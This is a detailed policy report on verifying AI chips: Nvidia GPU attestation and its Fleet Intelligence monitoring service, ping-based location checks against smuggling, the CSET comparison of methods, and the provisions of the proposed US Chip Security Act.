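To tell a new report from an old one, the verifier (the party checking the report) includes a single-use random number, called a nonce, in each request. The chip copies the nonce into the report before signing it. The verifier then checks that the signature is valid and that the report contains the nonce it sent. An old report contains an old nonce, and nobody without the chip's private key can change it and still produce a valid signature. If the nonce is 128 bits long, the chance that a given old report contains the right one is 1 in 2^128, or about 1 in 3 × 10^38.

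The nonce has to come from the party that wants the proof, or from someone that party trusts. Otherwise the nonce would show only that the report answered someone's request at some time.

Nvidia also uses a nonce when the verifier checks whether any of the certificates has been revoked, for example because a key has leaked. The response must contain this fresh number, so nobody can reuse an old response to hide a recent revocation.

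A fresh report shows the chip's state at about the time of the request. The chip could restart with different firmware an hour later, but according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), hardware mechanisms prevent any change to loaded firmware until the next reset.

### Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service

Software on the host collects the signed report and can send it to Nvidia's cloud-based Remote Attestation Service. The service must verify that a genuine Nvidia chip signed the report and that the measurements in it match the expected values.

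A verifier uses a chain of certificates to check that the chip is genuine. The H100's chain has five certificates, from Nvidia's root certificate down to the one for the attestation key, and each is used to verify the next. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver on the host. A tampered driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier that Gu and colleagues studied replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy before checking the chain.

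The service checks the measurements against reference values, which Nvidia creates each time it builds a new version of the driver or the VBIOS. Nvidia publishes these values in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests, each for a particular version. A wiki page of the IETF, the body that sets many internet standards, gives examples from Nvidia's catalogue, including a file for version 535.104.05 of the driver on the H100's type of chip.

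The service reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report, fetches the two matching files and compares each measurement with the values those files allow. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. The service then returns a pass or a fail in a token signed by Nvidia, so the customer can show the result to someone else. Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service adds that the checking software runs in an isolated enclave, which produces its own attestation.

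A check can fail even if no one has tampered with the chip, for example because a certificate has expired or the service couldn't fetch a reference file. Nvidia's results list these problems separately, so a verifier can distinguish them from a measurement that doesn't match.

Customers can check their reports without sending them to Nvidia, because anyone can download the reference values and Nvidia supplies software that compares them with the measurements locally. Nvidia's guide labels the cloud service *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. Intel runs a separate verification service for its CPUs, but in the combined design Intel documents, Nvidia's service still checks the GPU. Whichever option customers choose, Nvidia issues the certificates and writes the reference values, so they still rely on Nvidia to vouch for its own product.

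According to its privacy notice, Nvidia also collects IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU from each check, and deletes them when it no longer needs them to provide the service, keep it secure or fix faults.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia uses this process in Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for companies that own or rent large numbers of its GPUs. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as optional software that customers install themselves. According to Converge Digest, it became generally available in May 2026 and is free for customers with Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

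The customer installs a program, called an agent, on each host. The agent collects telemetry about the GPUs, the links between them and the host, and sends it to Nvidia's cloud, where the customer can view it on a dashboard. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, meaning it reports on the machine without changing the host's settings. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, and customers can read it or save a sample of the output to see what leaves their machines.

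The agent also collects signed measurements from each GPU and sends them to the Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or a fail. The dashboard shows the result beside the machine's temperature and utilisation. The verifier has to trust the agent to report this telemetry correctly, but it doesn't have to trust the agent for the measurements, because each GPU signs its own.

These integrity checks run on demand or at a regular interval. Nvidia's *Configuration* guide lists a default interval of 24 hours and a minimum of five minutes, while telemetry goes out every minute by default. The customer can also turn attestation off or remove a machine from the service. That choice suits a tool that helps companies find faulty machines, but an outside inspector could rely on the checks only if a law or contract required the owner to keep them running.

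At its general release, Fleet Intelligence supported Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but its attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes show that version 1.4 added monitoring for two older generations, Ampere and Ada Lovelace. A Hopper chip such as the H100 can produce a signed report in confidential-computing mode, so the lack of attestation on Hopper is a limit of the service rather than of the chips. But Nvidia's *DEB Installation* guide says that Fleet Intelligence performs attestation only on Blackwell or newer GPUs, and only on machines that are not in that mode. An inspector who relied on Fleet Intelligence would therefore get no proof about the firmware on any H100.

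Customers can also download a digitally signed inventory of their machines, which Nvidia recommends for audits, regulatory compliance and supply-chain checks. Nvidia's signature proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that everything in it is true. For example, the service groups machines into "compute zones", which usually correspond to a site or a cloud region. According to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide, the agent supplies each zone's name, which the customer chooses during installation. If the customer enters the wrong city, the signed inventory will include that error.

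Missing reports are also hard to interpret. A machine may stop reporting because it has left the service, but it may also have broken down or lost its network connection, and the dashboard would show either of those problems as offline. Customers can have the service automatically remove offline machines after a set period, though the machines still appear in inventory reports.

### What a pass leaves open

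The table shows which questions an outsider could answer with a pass from the Remote Attestation Service.

| Question | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| Did Nvidia make this chip? | Yes, if the root of trust and Nvidia's keys are secure |
| Does the chip run firmware that Nvidia built? | Yes, at the time of the report |
| Is it the newest version? | The result gives the version number, and the verifier has to decide whether it is recent enough |
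| Are the chip's debugging functions switched off? | The result lists this as a separate item |
| Does the firmware contain mistakes or hidden functions? | Nothing |
| Where is the chip, and who owns it? | Nothing |
| Who is using the chip, and for what? | Nothing |

The reliability of a chip's report about its firmware depends on the chip's internal protections. *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on confidential computing for AI, concludes only that when all the measurements match, the verifier assumes the GPU is in an expected state.

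Suppose a cloud company buys Blackwell GPUs legally, installs Fleet Intelligence and rents the chips over the internet to a customer who is legally barred from using them. Each day the agent requests a report from every chip, and every chip passes because the certificates are genuine, the nonce is fresh and the firmware matches Nvidia's reference values. These results are correct, but the service doesn't check who is using the chips. Nvidia's current list has 31 items for each GPU, and none of them describes a customer, a place or a workload.

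A smuggled chip with its original firmware would also pass attestation, but each result includes a unique identifier for the GPU. A regulator with a record of who bought each chip and access to the attestation results could match the identifier to the buyer and ask why the chip was in someone else's machine. However, the chip's new owner would first have to request a check.

Attestation could do more for governance if future firmware did more, such as recording how much computation the chip had done. Passing attestation would then show that the record came from the code Nvidia released, not from a copy the owner had altered. Attestation would cover only what the firmware recorded, so someone would first have to design the recording function and put it into the chips.

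Nvidia's GPU reports do not identify the AI program a customer runs. A developer could in principle use similar techniques to prove facts about a training run without revealing the model or the data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such proposals, concludes that this approach still needs research and development before regulators could use it on AI accelerators.

### Confidential computing

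Nvidia developed GPU attestation as part of confidential computing, which it sells to customers who want to process sensitive data on computers that other people operate. A hospital, for example, might want to analyse patient records in a cloud company's data centre without letting the company read them. Nertney and Mandakolathur say demand comes partly from data privacy laws, including Europe's General Data Protection Regulation and the main US law on health records, and from AI companies' wish to protect valuable models.

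The customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, an isolated part of the host whose memory the CPU encrypts, so the host needs an Intel or AMD processor with suitable security features. The customer's software in the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on secret keys and use them to encrypt the data they send each other. Gu and colleagues found that this encryption does not cover everything. For example, when the driver sends a command to the GSP, the host can still read most of the information attached to the command. The GPU's hardware blocks the host from accessing the GPU memory that holds the decrypted data.

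In this arrangement, the customer checks the GPU's attestation report and a CPU report on the virtual machine before any sensitive work begins. CUDA programs can run only after the GPU has passed attestation, but the customer decides whether to trust the chip with the data.

Gu and colleagues measured how far confidential-computing mode shuts the host out of an H100. Their program tried to read each of the roughly 4.2 million positions in the block of addresses the host uses to reach the GPU's control settings. In normal mode, 7.94% of the positions returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 positions) in confidential-computing mode. Nvidia does not document what most of these settings do, so the researchers could not tell whether those that still returned non-zero values posed a risk, and they asked the company to explain them.

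The protection has become broader since the H100. Blackwell GPUs encrypt the traffic between them over NVLink, while Hopper GPUs leave it unencrypted when a customer uses eight of them together in the mode Nvidia provides for this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that protects the model's weights, the users' prompts and the generated text on the CPU, in GPU memory and on the links between chips.

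A hospital that asks for an attestation can take its data elsewhere if it does not get an honest one. If these features were used for governance, a regulator would be checking the owner or user of the chips, who might not want it to receive a report. Confidential computing does not guarantee a report, because the machine's operator can always cut the power or the network connection.

Confidential computing also hides information that a regulator might want. Nvidia's chips switch off their performance counters in the full version of this mode, because detailed measurements could reveal what a customer's program is doing. A data centre's remote-management tools show little more than the chip's health. A cloud company renting out GPUs in this mode therefore knows less about its customers' work and would find it harder to notice a forbidden use.

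In 2025 researchers with physical access to servers broke protections of this kind, so an attestation is weaker evidence when the person being checked has the machine. Suppliers respond that confidential computing was never meant to withstand such attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Nvidia's design protects against "basic physical attacks", such as a device that monitors the connection between the CPU and the GPU, but not against "sophisticated physical attacks". Gu and colleagues describe the same exclusion for the CPU features that Nvidia's design depends on. They add that opening a modern GPU to examine its internal connections is difficult and could easily destroy it.

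The exclusion is easier to accept for the hospital than for a regulator. The cloud company has a reputation to protect, and its guards and locked rooms make it hard for anyone else to reach the servers. An owner who wanted to deceive a regulator could work on the machines in private for months, so the regulator would also need to check the hardware itself, for example with inspections or seals that show whether someone has opened a server.

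## How a chip's location can be checked

Attestation does not show whether a chip is in Singapore or Shanghai, because nothing in the chip's signed report depends on its location. The difference matters to the United States, which has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Most published work on checking chip locations is therefore about export controls and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces them.

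Chips often change hands several times before anyone uses them, and each sale is a chance to divert them. A chip designer may sell to a server manufacturer, which sells to a distributor, which sells to a reseller. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, says BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export.

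### Visits, returned chips and cameras

The most direct check is to send an inspector. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a visit in which the company would first hand over its export licence, a map of its racks and a list of serial numbers. The inspector would then pick chips at random, compare their serial numbers with the list and photograph them. Visits take a lot of labour, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and for cases where another check has raised suspicion.

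A small sample is enough to catch a buyer who has moved many chips. If a fraction p of a large stock is missing and the inspector asks to see n chips, the chance that at least one of them is missing is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including a missing chip if 10% of the stock is missing, but only an 18% chance if 1% is missing. In the second case, the inspector would need to ask for about 230 chips to have a 90% chance.

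These odds hold only if the inspector can tell a real chip from an imitation. A 2026 US indictment alleges that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China and staged non-working replicas for inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test whether the equipment works, and note that attestation from a running chip is stronger evidence than a serial number on a sticker.

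An inspection visit shows only where the chips are that day. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped the chips to China.

One proposal is for BIS to have chips sent in rather than travel to them. It would pick serial numbers at random from a central register and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Data centres already replace faulty chips routinely. In a fleet of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs, about 0.45% a year needed replacement. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a substitute chip.

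Inspecting a data centre by video costs less than visiting it. The inspector can watch through fixed cameras or direct an employee who carries a camera through the building. Because AI can now generate convincing live video, Avellar and Grunewald suggest making unpredictable requests, such as asking the employee to hold up a code or open a particular rack. They also warn against relying on inspections alone. Inspectors who visit only declared data centres will not find chips kept elsewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s partly because it depended heavily on routine inspections of facilities.

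### Records and network data

Auditors could also trace a random sample of chips by matching the invoices, shipping documents and warehouse receipts at each step. Smugglers can forge documents, so Avellar and Grunewald expect this to work only against those of low to moderate sophistication. Even honest records may not show where chips are now. BIS's export records give the total a buyer has received over time, which can differ from what the buyer's site holds today. Only some approved data centres have to keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year. Inventory software is more up to date, but it may rely on information the customer enters, such as the zone names in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence.

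A chip's internet connection gives some indication of its location. Internet addresses belong to network operators, many of which serve a particular region, and topology-based methods examine which networks a machine connects to. However, traffic often enters the public internet far from the machine that sent it, for example when a company routes all its offices through one gateway. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats network data as supporting evidence that is insufficient on its own.

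Satellite positioning would be more precise, but AI chips have no GPS receivers and the signals penetrate large buildings poorly.

### Timing a reply

Ping-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a short message and measures the time t until the reply arrives. In that time a signal can cover a distance of at most ct, where c is the speed of light. Since the signal has to travel to the chip and back, the chip's distance d from the server must satisfy

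d ≤ ct/2.

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives a reply 20 milliseconds later. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, and the signal has to go there and back, so the chip is at most 300 × 20 / 2 = 3,000 km away. It can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 km from Singapore.

Internet traffic mostly travels through glass fibre, where light moves at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the signal went through ordinary fibre all the way, the same reply puts the chip within about 2,000 km. Some links are faster, so the chip could be farther away, but the speed of light in a vacuum still limits the distance to 3,000 km.

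A chip shown to be outside Shanghai could still be elsewhere in China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, inside the 3,000 km limit, so a server in Singapore would need a reply within about 17 milliseconds to rule out Shenzhen. Parts of southern China are even closer. The server's position therefore matters as much as its clock, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing many servers near countries where the risk of smuggling is high.

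A slow reply does not prove that a chip is far away, because indirect cable routes and queues at routers also add delay. *Internet Location Verification* (2018) describes the queueing delays as random, since they depend on traffic and on the route a message takes. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the chip's maximum possible distance. A chip across the street from the server might take 40 milliseconds to reply on a congested line, which would show only that it was within 6,000 km. The inspector can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, which gives the tightest limit.

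The delay of each reply limits the chip to a circle around the server that measured it, so with several servers, the chip must be where the circles overlap. Network researchers have located computers this way since at least 2004. To get a best guess instead of a limit, an inspector can use past measurements to convert each delay into a likely distance, then find the place that best fits all the distances. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes several ways to do this. Unlike the limit, the best guess depends on the network behaving as it did in the past.

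A limit on the chip's distance from the server can be enough for export controls, where CNAS proposes using the method to answer questions such as whether a chip is outside China. The method also reveals less about the owner than GPS would. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for tamper-resistant security hardware in AI chips, describes a more private version in which the chip contacts the server and does the timing itself. The chip could then certify that it was in a permitted area without revealing even its approximate position.

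### What the chip and its firmware have to do

The server sends a new random number each time, and the chip signs it with its own key, as it does for attestation. Without the signature, any computer near the server could answer in the chip's place.

The timing limits how far away the chip can be only if the key cannot leave the chip, because it measures the distance to the key. As with attestation, the evidence is weaker when the person being checked has the machine, as a smuggler does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that better protection against extracting the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than they are with current chips.

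The firmware receives the server's message, has the chip sign the random number and sends back the result. It has to do this quickly because the time it takes counts towards t. A chip that needs two milliseconds to sign looks up to 300 km further away than it is. The server does the timing, so nobody has to trust the chip's clock. In the more private version, where the chip times the server, the inspector has to trust the firmware to measure and report the time correctly.

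Avellar and Grunewald say manufacturers would have to supply a secret key in secure storage on each chip, a narrow interface through which the chip can answer landmark servers, and software to handle the exchange. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, points out in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that Nvidia's chips already contain the key. Because the chips check the signature on firmware, neither BIS nor a chip's owner could add the interface and software without Nvidia.

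This could take as little as six months, according to an estimate Transformer cites from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Avellar and Grunewald estimate about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible but estimates that it would take two to four years.

Avellar and Grunewald take their cost figures from IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Writing the firmware would cost less than $1 million. A network of 100 to 500 landmark servers, at about $25,000 each per year, would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. These figures exclude the staff who would investigate suspicious replies. Grunewald works at IAPS, so the two reports' estimates are not independent.

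Well-resourced owners may be able to interfere with the network or the servers so that a chip seems to be somewhere else. A reply that matches the chip's claimed location is therefore weaker evidence that the chip is there when the owner could be a state than when the owner could only be an ordinary smuggler.

### The CSET study

The most thorough comparison of these methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University. It assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The Malaysian case shows why repeatability matters, since a single visit there found every chip in its place.

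Of the methods CSET considered, only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that all the others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. The table shows these results beside Avellar and Grunewald's ratings of effectiveness. A dash means the study did not rate the method separately.

| Method | Avellar and Grunewald | CSET |
|---|---|---|
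| On-site inspection | High | Meets all four criteria |
| Ping-based verification | High | Meets all four criteria |
| Returning chips for inspection | High | Falls short |
| Video inspection | Medium | Falls short |
| Export documents | Low | – |
| Inventory software | – | Falls short |
| GPS and network topology | – | Falls short |

The studies disagree most about having owners return chips. Avellar and Grunewald give this method their top rating, but warn that an owner might send an imitation or a different chip with the right serial number. Embassy staff could reduce that risk by powering up each chip and requesting an attestation. The method would then depend on the same keys as pings, and would still need couriers and storage.

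CSET compared the two methods that passed, pings and physical inspections, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. It modelled how much each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is probably partly because a landmark server costs about the same whether it checks a thousand chips or a hundred thousand, while every inspection adds to the cost. CSET expects the advantage of pings to grow as companies install more chips. It would reserve inspections for following up leads.

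Simulations depend on their assumptions, and a method can be cost-effective even if it misses most smuggling. CSET describes the cost of location checks as "feasible but non-trivial". It expects the checks to give investigators leads and make smugglers spend money on evasion. Feldgoise said the added cost might make some smugglers give up, but that nobody can know how many.

CSET also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention, including limited precision. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, too coarse to distinguish reliably between neighbouring data centres. Light covers 32 km of fibre and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a short wait in a router can cause an error of that size. Such an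 error hardly matters when checking whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but it matters more if a licence names a particular building.

Pings also can't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might run cloud services for a US company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The GPU's replies would look the same in both cases. The article also argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale. That objection applies less to pings, because they don't require anyone to follow a chip continuously or work out which server contains it.

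CSET recommends that BIS let companies choose their own method at first, as long as it meets the four criteria. After a test period, BIS could require the best method or continue to let companies choose. One body should be responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be and for reporting when it is elsewhere, even after several sales. If each owner had to report on its own chips, a smuggler who acquired them would become responsible for reporting them. The responsible body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party.

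CSET proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip designer has a conflict because it may lose a customer each time it reports a diverted chip. Nvidia has developed a version of the method that measures delays to servers it runs itself.

### Trials on real chips

Avellar and Grunewald report a successful prototype on Nvidia's H100. They call it rudimentary and give no figure for its accuracy. The prototype shows that a chip already on sale can take part in the exchange, but not how well the method would work across thousands of data centres with different networks. Voltgrid News reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That figure comes from Nvidia and measures how widely the tool is used, not how often it locates a chip correctly.

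A more useful trial would test chips in data centres whose positions the testers already know. It would measure how close the calculated limits come to the true distances, and how often a chip in the right place replies too slowly to confirm its location. That rate determines how many false alarms inspectors would have to handle.

Suppose BIS checks 100,000 chips, and the 2,000 that have been smuggled abroad all fail the test. If slow networks cause 1% of the other 98,000 to fail too, inspectors receive 2,980 alerts, and about two thirds of them point to smuggled chips. If only 200 chips have been smuggled, inspectors receive about 1,200 alerts at the same error rate, and only about one in six points to a smuggled chip.

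### Late and missing replies

A late reply means only that the test did not confirm the chip's location. The chip may have left the country, or its data centre may have a slow connection. A missing reply is as hard to interpret as a missing report in Fleet Intelligence, and it could also mean that a firewall blocked the server's messages.

The pattern of replies over time is more informative. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds for months and then always takes at least 60, something about the machine or its connection has changed. If all of one buyer's chips stop replying in the same week, a hardware fault is unlikely to be the cause. A quick reply to a server in another country is even better evidence, because it limits how far the chip can be from that server. A chip registered in Malaysia that replies to a server in Dubai within 2 milliseconds is no more than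 300 km from Dubai.

According to AI Frontiers, the benefit of location checks is that they help regulators decide where to use their limited resources. Avellar and Grunewald propose running pings continuously, inspecting by video when something looks wrong, and sending inspectors if doubts remain. A failed check would then lead to a request for an explanation, because treating it as proof of smuggling would punish companies with poor connections.

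The inspector also needs to know which chips should respond, because nobody will notice if an unregistered chip fails to respond. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend a central register of chips and their intended locations, although they doubt that resellers and governments everywhere would cooperate.

### What share of diverted chips the checks could find

Nobody can directly calculate what share of smuggled chips goes undetected, because the total number smuggled is unknown. Feldgoise says it matters greatly whether that share is 50% or 90%. A method that doubled the number of known smuggled chips would find all the remaining ones if 50% were hidden, but only a ninth of them if 90% were.

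Epoch AI, a research group, has two ways of estimating how many AI chips are smuggled into China. One uses evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and the other uses evidence of sales inside China. Every smuggled chip must pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree. Both rely on indictments and press investigations, which cover only discovered schemes.

The share would also depend on which chips had to take part. For the hundreds of thousands already in China, it would probably be close to zero. Their owners have no reason to install firmware that reports the chips' location, and without a register going back to the original sale, nobody could infer anything from a chip's failure to report.

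Location checks could detect a much larger share of smuggled chips among new exports if every chip had to be registered and reply to pings regularly. A chip that has moved from Malaysia to China cannot send a genuine reply fast enough to pass the check in Malaysia, so ordinary smuggling should produce a late or missing reply. But Avellar and Grunewald point out that pings work only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so they cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage. A deadline for each chip's first reply would reduce this gap by alerting inspectors to missing shipments, though perhaps weeks after they had crossed the border.

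## Location checks in law and company policy

Owners of AI chips have little reason to take part in location checks unless a law or a supplier requires it. By early December 2026, US congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act, a bill on tracking exported AI chips, in a larger package that Congress was expected to pass. Nvidia had also announced that some of its foreign customers would have to use its monitoring tool.

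### The Chip Security Act in Congress

Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the bill in the House on 15 May 2025. Seven other members joined him, four of them Democrats (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version that gave the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, more time to act. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Rehman (2026) assumes that pressure from the chip industry explains the delay.

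Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets US defence policy. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so a measure included in it has a good chance of becoming law.

In late June 2026, Huizenga offered the text of the act as an amendment to the House's version of the NDAA. The House Rules Committee set a structured rule for the debate, so members could vote on the amendment only if the committee selected it. The House passed its NDAA in July by 216 votes to 212, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026).

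The act also had a route through the Senate's NDAA. A news item that Senator Jim Banks's office republished, *Tech* (2026), reported in mid-July that the bill's managers would include the act in their package of changes. They also planned to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China for 18 months, and the MATCH Act, on chip-making equipment. But Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the bill because of its cost and their opposition to the Iran war.

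Interest in the bills grew in November after press reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia. The US government suspects Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

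The next day, the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent the bills needed. The newspaper's unnamed sources said leaders of both chambers had already agreed to put all three bills in the final NDAA. The White House often presses for final changes at this stage. In 2025 Nvidia campaigned, with White House support, to keep an earlier chip-export bill out of that year's NDAA.

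On 6 December, Banks's office released remarks in which he was still urging the Senate to pass the measures, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The Chip Security Act was therefore in the planned package but not yet law, since both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it.

### What the June text would require

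Huizenga's amendment details what the bill's sponsor wanted in June, but not what the House passed. Al-Eqtisadiah's sources said the three bills had changed only slightly by December. Even a slight change could matter, because much of the amendment's effect depends on a few phrases.

Under the central requirement, each AI chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country would need a "chip security mechanism" for verifying whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern". These are the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others the Secretary of Commerce adds.

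Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, defines a chip security mechanism very broadly. It can rely on software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and the definition gives four examples:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the buyer has permission to keep the chips
- periodic statements by a US company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that none of the chips is missing
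- ping-based location verification with a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware
- any other method, or combination of methods, that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip

The "attestations" in the amendment are statements in which a person at the company vouches for the chips. They are unrelated to the signed reports that chips produce. The company must also certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This option would suit a large US cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad.

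Rehman, who has no legal training, objects to the word "periodic" in the first example, which is the same in the March version. If owners know when inspectors will come, they can move chips in time for the visit. The Malaysian case shows this risk is real. But "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits, so the Commerce Department could require them in its regulations.

The requirement covers only products for data centres. It leaves out CPUs, chips that mainly route network traffic, and any chip inside the United States. A company that manufactures chips to someone else's design would have no duties, so designers such as Nvidia and the companies that sell or hold the chips would be responsible.

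The table shows the main deadlines, with the dates that would follow if the act became law on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Deadline | Date in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the mechanisms the department plans to propose | 210 days after enactment | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days after enactment | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule | One year after enactment | 31 December 2027 |
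| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years after enactment | 31 December 2028 |
| Last date to require mechanisms identified in that assessment | Two years after the assessment | 31 December 2030 |

Rehman considers these periods far too long for a technology that changes as fast as AI, but points out that they are upper limits, so the department could act sooner.

### Failed checks, tampering and the waiver

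The final rule may require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where the law allows. These reports would include evidence that someone had tampered with a chip or tried to disable, falsify or bypass the check.

A company would therefore have to report a failed check even if it had no evidence of smuggling. This would give investigators early leads, but it could also produce many false alarms. In the earlier example of slow networks, companies would have to report 980 chips that had never moved. The amendment directs the Secretary to first allow a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, which would let a company repeat a failed test before reporting it.

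The amendment does not specify who must report, and the Secretary would have to ask for public comments on this when proposing the regulations. The text would allow CSET's recommendation that a single body be responsible for each chip, even after several sales, but it would also allow a rule that made each owner report on its own chips.

The Secretary could also keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user, and could require anyone in the supply chain to provide this information. This record could become the central register that Avellar and Grunewald called for, but the amendment does not require the Secretary to keep it.

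The Secretary could waive any of the requirements after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and finding that three conditions were met. The mechanisms would have to place an undue burden on US competitiveness and be inconsistent with national security. Foreign AI chips outside the act's reach would also have to be on the market in sufficient volume to cause problems that existing export-control powers had not adequately addressed. Congress would receive at least 30 days' notice, with a quantitative analysis.

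These conditions seem meant for cases where buyers could get comparable chips from a country that does not track them. The act might then reduce US companies' sales without keeping computing power from China. Together, the three conditions make it hard for a company to use the waiver merely because it finds the checks expensive.

### Why existing firmware, software and audits are the likely means

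The amendment includes rules of construction, which tell officials and courts how to interpret the text. Under these rules, nothing in the amendment directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means making a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area. The same applies to location checks that need physical changes to hardware and to mechanisms that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity.

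The amendment would not direct the Secretary to require kill switches, but it would not ban them either, and another of its rules leaves the Secretary's enforcement powers under other laws unchanged. A Secretary who wanted to require a kill switch could not cite the amendment as an instruction from Congress.

The timetable also favours methods that already exist. The first set of mechanisms must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law, and the final rule is due a year later. A method that needed a new circuit could not be used until a new generation of chips was made, and it could not be added to chips already in warehouses.

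That leaves audits and company statements, which need no change to firmware, and checks that use existing hardware. On Nvidia's chips, ping-based verification would need an update but no new circuits. Any part of the update that ran as firmware would need Nvidia's signature, so the Commerce Department could order the check but would need the company's cooperation to build it.

Estimates of how long this would take range from six months to four years. If the shortest estimate is right, Nvidia could start when the department reported its plans to Congress and finish around the time of the final rule. If the longest estimate is right, the department would have to rely on audits and company statements at first.

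The department might also choose audits alone. The version the House committee passed in March required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires them only when consistent with the department's own recommendations, which gives the department much more say over how strict the checks are. The department could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. Some lawmakers already doubt its commitment. Reuters reports growing criticism of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the department's oversight of Nvidia's exports and its refusal to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist.

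Stronger mechanisms could follow. The assessment due after two years must examine ways to prevent tampering, their effect on a chip's performance, and whether they could introduce new vulnerabilities. It must also estimate the cost of defeating them on a large scale. The rule about physical changes mentions only location checks, so the Secretary could perhaps still require new hardware that protects a chip's keys against tampering.

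### The dispute over feasibility

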